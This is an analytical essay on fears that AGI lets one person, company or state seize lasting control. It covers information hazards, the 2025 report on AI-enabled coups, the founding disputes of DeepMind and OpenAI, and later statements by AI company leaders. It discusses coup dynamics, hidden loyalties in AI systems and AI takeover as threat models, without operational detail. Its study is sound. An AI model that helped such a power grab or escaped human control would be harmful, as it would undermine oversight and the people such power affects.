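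Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, but Hanson also feared a war started by a false warning. If nobody can become a singleton through AGI, then a warning that someone will is false, and a war fought over it would result from an error. People deciding whether to publish such a warning don't know whether it is true, so they have to consider both possibilities.

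Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices one may conclude that the idea is valuable. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former intelligence officer, helped make it a bestseller in the 1980s. Bostrom admits that studying existential risk might do more harm than good, though he likes to believe that on balance it reduces the danger. He doesn't try to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, so his paper gives reasons to be careful but doesn't make a general case for silence.

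### Giving people ideas about coups

Writers on AI-enabled coups face this problem most directly, because they describe how a small group might seize power. Rose Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, acknowledges that work against the danger could backfire by giving power-seekers ideas or rousing opposition to safeguards among those who stand to gain. It could also set off a scramble in which people try to seize power because they think everyone else is about to. The founding of OpenAI, which the next section examines, may be an early, milder case of such a scramble.

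A safeguard can also weaken one would-be controller and strengthen another. Government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar notes that some people who work on the risk of deliberate power grabs worry mostly about the head of an AI company, while others worry mostly about a head of state, so they may disagree about whether a given safeguard helps.

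Hadshar recommends less hostile language, such as "power concentration" in place of "power grabs", and advises most people to keep the risk in mind without working on it directly. She prefers work that a power-seeker would find hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits for hidden loyalties in AI systems. Detailed accounts of how a seizure of power might unfold would be more useful to such a person.

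This advice is hard to follow consistently. Hadshar herself worked with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden on *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. In a post about the report, Davidson writes that one person taking over the world would be really bad, but he also suggests what that person's best strategy might be. Such a suggestion can alert defenders, but it can also advise an attacker. The three evidently judged the warning worth the risk. Davidson says he is concerned because he considers the danger about as important as a takeover by AI itself but much more neglected.

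Davidson also describes how soldiers' expectations decide real coups, much as people bring about Hanson's total war by expecting it. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), he summarizes Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. According to Singh, a military coup depends mainly on whether soldiers expect it to succeed, since most of them want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. A minority can therefore win even if most of the army opposes it, as long as the opponents don't know how many others feel the same.

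But expectations can protect a government too. Davidson agrees that a third of an army could not defeat the other two thirds if they knew they were united against it. He adds that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of each other, so a president would find it very hard to get their help in a coup. This is a reason to discuss the danger openly, separate from any concerning technical defences. If soldiers, officials and engineers say publicly that they would refuse to help, each has more reason to expect support from the rest.

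That protection would weaken if robots replaced soldiers, and Davidson told Filan that it might be legal to program them to follow the head of state's orders. Machines would not need to guess one another's intentions, so the discussion will do the most good while people still hold the jobs and can insist on rules for the systems that replace them.

### The case for publishing

The simplest argument for publication is that people cannot prepare for a danger they have never heard of. Legislators will not require audits for secret loyalties in AI systems if they don't know such loyalties are possible. Hadshar adds that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today, who would lose out if a small group took control. A warning should therefore reach many more potential defenders than attackers, though one attacker with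 AGI might be more powerful than many defenders without it.

The other argument is that ambitious people may think of the idea unaided. To use invented figures, suppose that without public warnings there would be a 40 per cent chance that somebody would try to gain sole control through AGI, and a 50 per cent chance that the attempt would succeed, making the overall risk 20 per cent. If warnings raised the chance of an attempt to 60 per cent, they would reduce the overall risk only if better preparation cut the attempt's chance of success to less than a third. But if the idea is so obvious that the chance of an attempt would be 90 per cent without warnings and 95 per cent with them, cutting the chance of success from 50 to 47 per cent would be enough.

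History suggests that people think of seeking supremacy without being prompted. Russell and von Neumann considered how the United States might exploit its nuclear monopoly more than half a century before Bostrom wrote about singletons, and Shulman assumed in 2008 that any president who understood a decisive lead in AI would want the state to hold it. A ruler is less likely to work out unaided how AGI could store a founder's values and enforce them for millions of years. Ambitious people therefore probably learn little from warnings that someone could use AGI to dominate the world, but they may learn much more from detailed accounts of how to make that domination permanent.

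## DeepMind and OpenAI: fear of a single controller, 2010 to 2019

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI knew the warnings about superintelligence before either company had built much. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* by 2015, the year they founded OpenAI with several others. Musk later sued the company, and the case made many of the founders' private emails public. These emails are better evidence of motive than speeches, although people also try to impress each other in private.

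### One laboratory for all of humanity

Demis Hassabis started DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He had met Legg at a lecture on AI safety. At the lecture, Legg predicted that by about 2030 AI systems would be cleverer than people and might start to threaten them, the biographer Sebastian Mallaby told Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*.

In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) reports that Hassabis thought a "singleton" scenario offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists to a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. The idea drew partly on the Manhattan Project and partly on *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who trains on a space station to save humanity.

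Bostrom's singleton is a decision-maker at the top of the world order, but Hassabis had in mind something much smaller. In an interview published in Pethokoukis's *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026), Mallaby describes Hassabis's scenario as one leading laboratory whose united team would release AI for all of humanity. With no competitor close behind, the team could test a system 25 times before anyone used it.

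Mallaby calls this belief crazy in retrospect but understandable in 2010. AI could not yet recognise a cat in a photograph, and everyone who strongly believed in it could have attended the same conference in San Francisco. A single laboratory seemed possible because so few people wanted to build AGI.

Such a laboratory would have had no power to tax anyone or to stop an army. It could have led to a singleton in Bostrom's sense only if it had kept its monopoly until it had AGI, that AGI could have overpowered every state, and whoever controlled the laboratory had chosen to use it that way. Hassabis wanted the monopoly for safety, and nothing in Mallaby's account suggests that he wanted to rule. But a monopoly would have made a singleton easier to establish, because a lone laboratory's AGI would at first face no equal, while several laboratories of similar strength might restrain one another.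 Nobody else would have the technology during the years the lone laboratory spent on careful testing.

The Manhattan Project shows that the sequence can fail, since the American nuclear monopoly never became supremacy. Its scientists also had little say over what they had made. Mallaby reminded Goldsmith that Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory, hoped to influence President Truman's nuclear policy, and that Truman threw him out of his office.

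Hassabis lost much of his control long before he had anything like AGI. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, the terms ruled out military uses of its AI and required an ethics committee separate from Google's management. Google went back on the arrangement, according to Mallaby, and from 2016 to 2019 Hassabis secretly fought for an independent oversight board. According to the podcast Unsupervised Learning, he also nearly took DeepMind out of Google, with a secret $1 billion pledge from the investor Reid Hoffman, but never used this leverage. Google never created the board. Anyone who hopes to run one careful project for humanity may therefore find that its owner controls it.

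Mallaby had unusual access to Hassabis. *The Infinity Man*, a review of Mallaby's book, finds that his portrait of Hassabis is meant to reassure readers that they would rather have Hassabis reach AGI first than Musk or Altman. But Mallaby told Goldsmith that one could call it hypocrisy that Hassabis's present conduct doesn't match his beliefs about safety.

### "Someone other than Google"

Musk had invested in DeepMind, and early in 2014 he tried to buy it. Hassabis chose Google, which could more credibly promise enough computing power. Musk has since said that OpenAI exists because of his arguments with Larry Page, one of Google's founders. Page reportedly looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing until the best one won, and called Musk a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side. If this is what alarmed Musk, he feared who would be in control at least as much as he feared a single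 controller.

Altman made the preventive argument in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He thought that almost definitely nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit organisation. Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

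Altman does not explain in the email what Google would do wrong. The project he describes is similar to the one Hassabis wanted, and both men compared their projects to the Manhattan Project. Both hoped that a small group of exceptional people would build AGI for everybody's benefit, and each preferred a group he had helped choose.

In June, Altman wrote that the project would aim to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, since a future with widely distributed power seemed the safest. He proposed in the same email that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Although the plan was meant to distribute power, five people would decide what was good for the world when that was unclear: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

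OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. In a draft of the announcement, Altman wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Greg Brockman, another founder, later gave a reason in proposed answers to questions from *Wired*, writing that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

That is an argument for pluralism, and it works only if OpenAI's knowledge spreads. Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the published emails warned Musk that giving away AI research could make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, a founder who had come from Google, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the finished technology, but OpenAI did not have to share the science.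 Musk replied, "Yup". They had good reason to be cautious, since an unscrupulous group might use published methods to build something dangerous, but secrecy would also leave other groups less able to keep OpenAI in check.

On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI and seemed to be "planning to go to war over this". The next day, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. This was a mild version of what Hanson had feared, since the two companies were competing only through salaries.

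In a February 2016 email discussing pay, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its winning would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He did not explain the phrase. He may have meant Hassabis's hope for a single laboratory, which he could have heard about at a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. Mallaby reports that Musk and Hoffman attended the meeting, listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI, which Hassabis regarded as a double-cross. If that is what Musk meant, he was treating a plan for one research team as a plan for one ruler. The first might lead to the second if the team's AGI could overpower everyone else, but Musk did not make that argument in the email.

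### The founders turn the warning on Musk

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that building AGI would take far more computing power than they could afford. Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman in July that the company needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". One way was to get exclusive access to new chips from the start-up Cerebras. He thought the chips would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition if they worked. He wrote that with enough money, OpenAI would have a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

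This is very different from having many agents with about the same capabilities. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to be far enough ahead to shape what came next, though he did not propose that it rule anything. Nine days later, Musk brought up a rival besides DeepMind when he sent the others an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project, though he did not know when.

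The founders then had to settle who would run the for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, listed what Brockman and Sutskever wanted in notes from late August. They insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Zilis thought they would accept nearly full control by Musk for the first two or three years, provided he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. Sutskever had estimated in July that AGI was at least four years away, so they could expect that period to end before AGI arrived. Musk called the list "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage Brockman and Sutskever to start their own company.

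According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. He also said on a call that he did not care about the shares for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so its summary of what he wanted is not neutral, and the emails it reproduces are more useful.

In mid-September, Musk proposed that the main investors appoint four directors and the ordinary shareholders elect three. He would hold most of the main investors' votes, and he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members. At 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

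But his own rules made that growth uncertain, because a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could keep a newcomer out, so Musk's four appointees could have preserved their majority indefinitely. He may have fully intended to dilute his power, but the proposal left that decision to him.

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted. On 20 September, the day after they had considered making a final commitment, they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he did not want such control, but they had learned during the negotiation that it was extremely important to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he also said he hated the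 job.

They reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He was concerned that Hassabis could create one, and they shared that concern. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave, but they disagreed because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was really on track to AGI.

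In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for not pressing the question of control because their shares seemed good enough.

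Musk replied nine minutes later that this was the final straw. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" by giving them free money to create a start-up. Altman wrote the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

This email is the best evidence in the record that a warning about dictatorship can restrain the people who repeat it. Sutskever and Brockman applied the warning to a partner they admired and whose money they needed. They also had a stake in the outcome, since Musk's control would have limited theirs, though they said they would give up shares and personal control to work with him. The deal stopped because two people had second thoughts the day after they had nearly agreed to it, and no rule or outside authority would have stopped it otherwise.

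In January 2018, Musk told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. He proposed moving it into Tesla, according to OpenAI, but the team did not want to work there, and he left the board in February. Before Musk left, Brockman sent him a plan that included custom chips, a huge data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020. Brockman also wanted OpenAI to say publicly that it would not risk destroying the world to win a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. Like the physicist Arthur Compton, he thought losing to a rival was better than ending humanity.

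### What they said in public

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoiding uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Altman sent Musk a draft a week before publication, and Musk replied that it sounded fine.

In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. A preventive seeker should be willing to make this promise. But OpenAI would judge whether the other project's values were good enough, and its founders had already decided that DeepMind's were not. If OpenAI kept the promise, the two leading projects would become one, which is close to what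 Hassabis had wanted in 2010.

In the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), Musk said that a company or small group with superintelligence could take over the world. He added that an evil human dictator eventually dies, but an AI would not, so it could become an "immortal dictator" from which nobody could escape. In this scenario, the ruler's values are locked in because no successor ever takes over. Sutskever similarly warned in the film *iHuman* (2019) that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

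At a TechCrunch event in May 2019, Altman expressed concern about a different group, OpenAI's investors. He said that if OpenAI built AGI, it might capture the "light cone of all future value in the universe". The light cone is everything that a signal leaving Earth at the speed of light could ever reach. He thought it would clearly be wrong for one group of investors to have all that. Two months earlier, OpenAI had created a company whose first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, with anything above that limit going to the nonprofit.

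The limit kept investors from claiming all the wealth AGI might create, but it did not divide control of that wealth. All returns above the limit would go to an organisation whose eight board members included Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky. The rules gave some protection, because only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Even so, if Altman was right about how much wealth AGI could create, eight people would have had to decide what to do with most of it.

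The table sorts these statements by whose control they concern and by the reading of a single controller that they imply.

| Statement | Whose control | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's plan for one laboratory, from 2010 | His own team's | Goal, but for one AGI project and not a world ruler |
| Altman's email, May 2015 | Google's | Preventive |
| Musk's email, February 2016 | DeepMind's | Preventive |
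| Sutskever's email about hardware, July 2017 | OpenAI's | Goal, in a mild form |
| Sutskever and Brockman's email, September 2017 | Hassabis's and Musk's | Warning |
| OpenAI's Charter, April 2018 | Anyone's, including OpenAI's | Warning, with a promise to stop competing |
| Musk on an "immortal dictator", 2018 | A small group's, or an AI's own | Warning |
| Altman on the "light cone", May 2019 | OpenAI's investors' | Warning |
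| Sutskever on "infinitely stable dictatorships", 2019 | Unnamed rulers' | Warning |

Nobody in this record says that he wants to rule the world, and Musk expressly denied wanting to control the final AGI. Only weaker versions of that goal appear, namely a wish to run the project that builds AGI first or to choose the conditions in which it arrives. The record would probably look the same if some of the founders were more ambitious, since people seldom put such wishes in writing. Musk's 2017 demand for control is stronger evidence of what he wanted than anything he said about his intentions.

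### The trial

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it, Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission and enriching themselves. Musk sought $134 billion in damages and OpenAI's return to a nonprofit structure, according to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026). The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also did not address OpenAI's argument that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival AI business. The verdict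 therefore does not settle why OpenAI was founded or who betrayed its purpose.

The two sides gave the court opposite accounts of their motives, and the emails give each some support. Musk testified that he had given OpenAI $38 million of "essentially free funding", which it used to create a company worth $800 billion. He had made nearly the same complaint in his angry reply of September 2017, so he did not invent it for the trial. After the verdict he said he would appeal and, the Miami Herald reports, repeated that Altman and Brockman had seen OpenAI as a means to great wealth. Brockman and Sutskever had admitted in 2017 that money was influencing them.

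But Musk had not objected to making OpenAI a business. In November 2015 he suggested that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better than Altman's plan. In September 2017 his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies as a possible new form for OpenAI. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Musk's dispute with the others at that point was about who would control the company and how they would divide its shares.

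Accounts of why he left also differ. Legum notes that he cited a conflict with his role at Tesla, which was developing AI too. OpenAI says he left because he did not get majority ownership and full control. Both could be true, since he had wanted to make OpenAI part of Tesla and could not.

### Did fear create the second contender?

There is good evidence that fear of a single controller helped to create OpenAI. Altman gave Google's lead as a reason for the project in his first email about it, which was not written for the public. Musk told an aide in April 2016 that they had created OpenAI to keep AI's power widely distributed and out of the control of "any one company or person", though he was answering a journalist's question. Mallaby told Mounk that the early talks between Musk and Altman were all about safety and being more responsible than DeepMind. Mallaby even thinks Altman may have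 been sincere about this in 2015.

Musk's own conduct fits less well with a fear of a single controller. If he had bought DeepMind in 2014, he would have been the sole owner of the world's most advanced AGI project. In 2017 he asked for initial control of OpenAI, and in 2018 he wanted to bring it into a company he ran. Mallaby describes him as still bitter a year after his bid failed. This suggests that he objected more to other people having control than to one person having it.

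A preventive motive could explain some of the same behaviour. Musk thought that Google was winning and that only Tesla could raise enough money to compete, so he might have sought control because he believed nobody else could stop Google. His behaviour after the threat receded might have distinguished the two motives, but the threat did not recede between 2014 and 2018. He founded a third contender, xAI, in 2023, but that does not settle the question either, because by then he also saw OpenAI as a threat.

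Money seems to have been less of a motive in OpenAI's founding than in the later quarrels. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the first researchers, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory but joined OpenAI for a small fraction of that and some Y Combinator stock. Rivalry probably mattered more. Musk wrote in 2016 that OpenAI would get "whipped by Deepmind" if it failed to hire the best people, which sounds as much like a competitor's worry as a fear of dictatorship.

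Other contenders would probably have appeared anyway. Facebook already had a large AI laboratory, which by Sutskever's estimate had 15,000 to 20,000 graphics processors in 2017, when OpenAI had 600. Mallaby thinks rival attempts were bound to follow once AI began to work. But few organisations were openly trying to build AGI in 2015, and Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not want Google to be first. Their fear seems to have brought the race forward and determined who took part, even if it was not the only cause.

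Hassabis's plan would have concentrated power in one laboratory, but it would also have let that laboratory slow down. The founders of OpenAI reduced the danger of concentrated power, but they also gave up the chance for one laboratory to slow AI development on its own. Mallaby told Pethokoukis that if Hassabis closed Google DeepMind tomorrow, AI development would hardly slow, because so many other laboratories would carry on.

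## What AI company leaders have said since 2023

Sam Altman told Musk in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AGI first. By 2026, Altman ran one of the companies that people feared would control AGI. According to a criminal complaint cited in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house early on 10 April that year, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside.

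In a blog post after the attack, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". He explained that the ring was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself. According to PC Gamer's *It has a real ring of power dynamic to it*, his solution was to share the technology.

Altman was describing control as a goal, and he saw the danger in the wish to be the controller. His warning therefore covers someone who seeks control only to keep it from a rival, as he had proposed to do in 2015. It also covers OpenAI. *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI Cutting Corners on Safety*, a 2025 LessWrong post, had already listed eight ways the ring might have corrupted Altman. A commenter added that OpenAI had been able to withhold shares it had already paid to employees if they criticised the company after leaving. The commenter thought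 this more revealing than Altman's manoeuvres against Musk or the board, because those were at least aimed at powerful opponents. OpenAI released former employees from these terms in 2024, after the terms became public. They matter because employees are often the first people who could warn that a company is seeking too much power.

### Access to AGI and control of it

Altman has named different would-be controllers at different times. His February 2025 essay *Three Observations* describes two likely paths, one in which individuals gain more control over AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to watch their populations and take away their autonomy. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published sixteen days after the attack on his house, instead contrasts power in the hands of the people with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence".

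The two fears are compatible, and the second is more awkward for the head of an AI company to voice. His main remedy for both is for OpenAI to put AGI in the hands of as many people as possible, which is also how the company makes money.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* points out that Altman's alternative to concentrated power focuses on giving users access rather than on having competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain a central provider and still present itself as a force for decentralisation. Variety inside a singleton differs from pluralism because a single provider's customers can pursue very different goals but cannot replace the provider if it turns against them.

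Suppose one company ran all the world's AI, kept 10 per cent of the computing power and divided the rest equally among eight billion people, so that everyone had a personal AGI. The company would still have as much computing power as about 890 million of its users combined, and unlike them it could direct all of it at one aim. It could also cut off any user's access.

In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, partly answer this objection. They write that a few institutions should not control most of the capability or most of the gains, and that many companies, communities and countries should be able to build AI as well as use it. They promise everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

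But their plan also aims to build an automated AI researcher. They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, and that AI doing AI research will soon determine the pace of progress. They argue that alignment researchers need this help too. If they are right about the pace, though, the company with the best automated researcher could pull away from everyone else while its customers were still using last year's system, and broad access to the finished product would do little to prevent that.

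In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes for himself and not for the company, explains more fully why access might not be enough. He observes that rulers have always needed soldiers and police to obey them, officials to run the state and workers to pay taxes, and that all these people could withhold their cooperation. If robots provide the force and data centres provide the revenue, a state may no longer need to bargain with its population, even if elections continue. Ball considers this kind of danger the largest in the long run.

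Ball does not want maximal decentralisation, because he thinks a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also have the wrong balance of power. He prefers the approach of the founders of the United States, who tried to set ambitious people and institutions against one another. He writes that no company or small group of companies should control the economy or the basic structure of society, a principle that would limit OpenAI's own success. Ball's account of pluralism is better than Altman's because it requires several centres of power, not only many users.

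### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to start Anthropic, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic* that the company had delayed its first Claude model partly to avoid starting a race. But in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed that one group of countries should try to win one.

A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI, Amodei's term for something close to AGI. It would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and keep chips and the machines that make them from its adversaries. It would then use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more of the world joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, and eventually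 they would do better to take the same offer and stop competing with democracies. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

This is the preventive reading applied to a group of states, since Amodei wants democracies to lead so that autocracies do not. The phrase "eternal 1991" goes further, describing a lasting order that he would welcome. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* calls his essay one of the most sophisticated accounts of a good outcome, and says that outcome might even secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies.

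The coalition would not have to be a singleton. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei specifies that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and he hopes that the whole world will eventually join. Members that could leave, or arm against one another, would have no common decision-maker. But a coalition that controlled the supply of chips and could defeat any outsider would have much of the supremacy in Bostrom's definition. If its members also bound themselves permanently to act together, it would be the stable alliance of leading powers that Bostrom gives as an example of a singleton.

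Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticized the proposal in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that if the West raced, China almost certainly would too, and both would neglect safety. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because he expected AGI to arrive before anyone knew how to control it, so both sides would lose whoever finished first. He wrote that Amodei and other supporters of the strategy agree that AI could take over but predict that they will keep control of theirs.

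Tegmark proposed that countries instead develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific tasks such as medical research or driving. Developers of AGI would first have to meet numerical safety standards, much as American regulators require builders of a nuclear reactor to show that its yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. Each country would adopt such standards out of self-interest, and the United States and China could then press the rest of the world to follow.

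One of Tegmark's readers pointed out that Tegmark and Amodei mainly disagree about whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The reader guessed that Amodei puts the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acts to prevent it, well above his estimate for an AI catastrophe. If a democratic lead would cut the risk of authoritarianism from 50 to 20 per cent, someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would accept up to 30 percentage points of extra risk of losing control. Anyone who, like Tegmark, expected a race to end in loss of control almost every time would reject that trade.

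Amodei's talk of permanence makes Tegmark's prediction about China more plausible. A Chinese official might wait out an American lead they expected to be temporary, but they would have much more to lose by waiting if they expected an "eternal 1991". The offer of shared benefits would make defeat more acceptable only if the official trusted the coalition to keep sharing once nobody could force it to.

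### AI companies on the list of suspects

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the parties that might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI came second. Non-democratic countries with large data centres came third, since a government could seize the machines on its territory. He put AI companies fourth, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

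He ranks companies low because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what an AI autocracy would need is illegal for a company to build. But they control data centres, have the greatest expertise and are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He thinks a company could use its products to brainwash its customers.

The order depends on treating companies and states as separate. A company that supplied the AI for a government's army, or an official who took over a company's systems, would combine the advantages of both. Amodei allows for this when he writes that people should watch the connection between AI companies and the government as well as the companies themselves.

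He also does not expect rivals to restrain a leader for long. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, so whoever is ahead may extend their lead and become hard to catch. He concludes that an authoritarian country must not reach this stage first. The same reasoning applies to democracies, so the "temporary" advantage he wanted for the coalition in 2024 might not be temporary. The coalition's members would then have to rely on their own laws to restrain whoever directed the coalition.

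Even a balance of power between countries would not satisfy him, because each could still repress its own people, as the three powers do in Orwell's *1984*. He therefore thinks democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He entirely rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He accepts autonomous weapons for defence, but fears that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

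Critics found it hard to accept warnings from a participant. The Decoder reported that some accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. The contract is consistent with Amodei's stated views, since he argues openly for supplying AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies of democracies. But it also means he is helping to arm the party he ranks second on his list. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can turn on them.

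*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Amodei treats nations as locked in competition and ignores the United Nations. It argues that if AI is as dangerous as its makers believe, competition between great powers is suicidally reckless and only international cooperation can make AI serve humanity. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, though he thinks countries might agree on restraint over biological weapons, because even dictators do not want a bioterrorist attack. His coalition is also a form of international cooperation, but outsiders would have to accept its founding members' terms.

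### Fear as a route to control

Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that he feared a future in which a few companies or people controlled AI and nobody else had a say. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) reports that he also worried about AI escaping human control, but thought that this fear could itself lead to a few people or companies controlling AI. He said some people are so taken with the risks and so eager to protect the world that they want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE wrote that he was almost certainly referring to Amodei.

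Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind and co-founder of Palantir, had made a more sweeping version of the argument in four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. He drew on the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition is a deceiver who rules the world before its end. Thiel argued that such a ruler would come to power today by constantly warning of catastrophe and promising peace and safety, and that people frightened of nuclear war, climate change or AI would accept a world state that halted science. He said that warnings from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others prepare the way for such a state.

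Thiel complains that people who list the dangers to humanity usually leave out a totalitarian world government, though he does not deny that technology could cause a catastrophe. His complaint is unfair to Bostrom, who warned about "turnkey totalitarianism" in the same paper that set out the case for global surveillance. But Thiel has identified a weakness in the case for surveillance. Its supporters ask people to accept a permanent power because of a danger that nobody can measure, and Caplan had already warned that people might exaggerate such dangers.

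Thiel's religious framing also leads him to expect a world state to grow out of regulation and fear, so he pays less attention to the possibility that a company or a single government could dominate the world by winning a technology race. Someone who wanted to establish a singleton that way could agree with everything he says against regulators. Palantir also sells software that combines a government's records about individuals, which would be useful to a future surveillance state.

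Altman's position is less clear than Thiel's. Two months before the Senra interview, he and Pachocki had called for an international organisation that would coordinate the leading AI projects and allow the world to slow them down. A body able to slow every leading project would need considerable powers of inspection and enforcement. It would limit some people's liberty for the sake of safety, a trade-off that Altman criticised in August.

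Amodei's proposals for regulation are in some ways more modest. In his June essay, he compares the regulator he wants to the US agency that certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test the most powerful models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. He would limit this power to dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would include protection against political favouritism. A government could still abuse the power, for example by delaying a company it disliked. But testing models for four specific dangers is far narrower than controlling the world, and Altman's remark is little help in deciding how much liberty to give up for a given gain in safety.

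### Does leading disperse power?

Altman and Amodei respond similarly to the charge that they want power for themselves. Each argues that somebody will build AGI, and that his side can spread the benefits only if it is among the leaders. Altman would give everyone an AGI, and Amodei would have the democracies share AI with any country that joined them.

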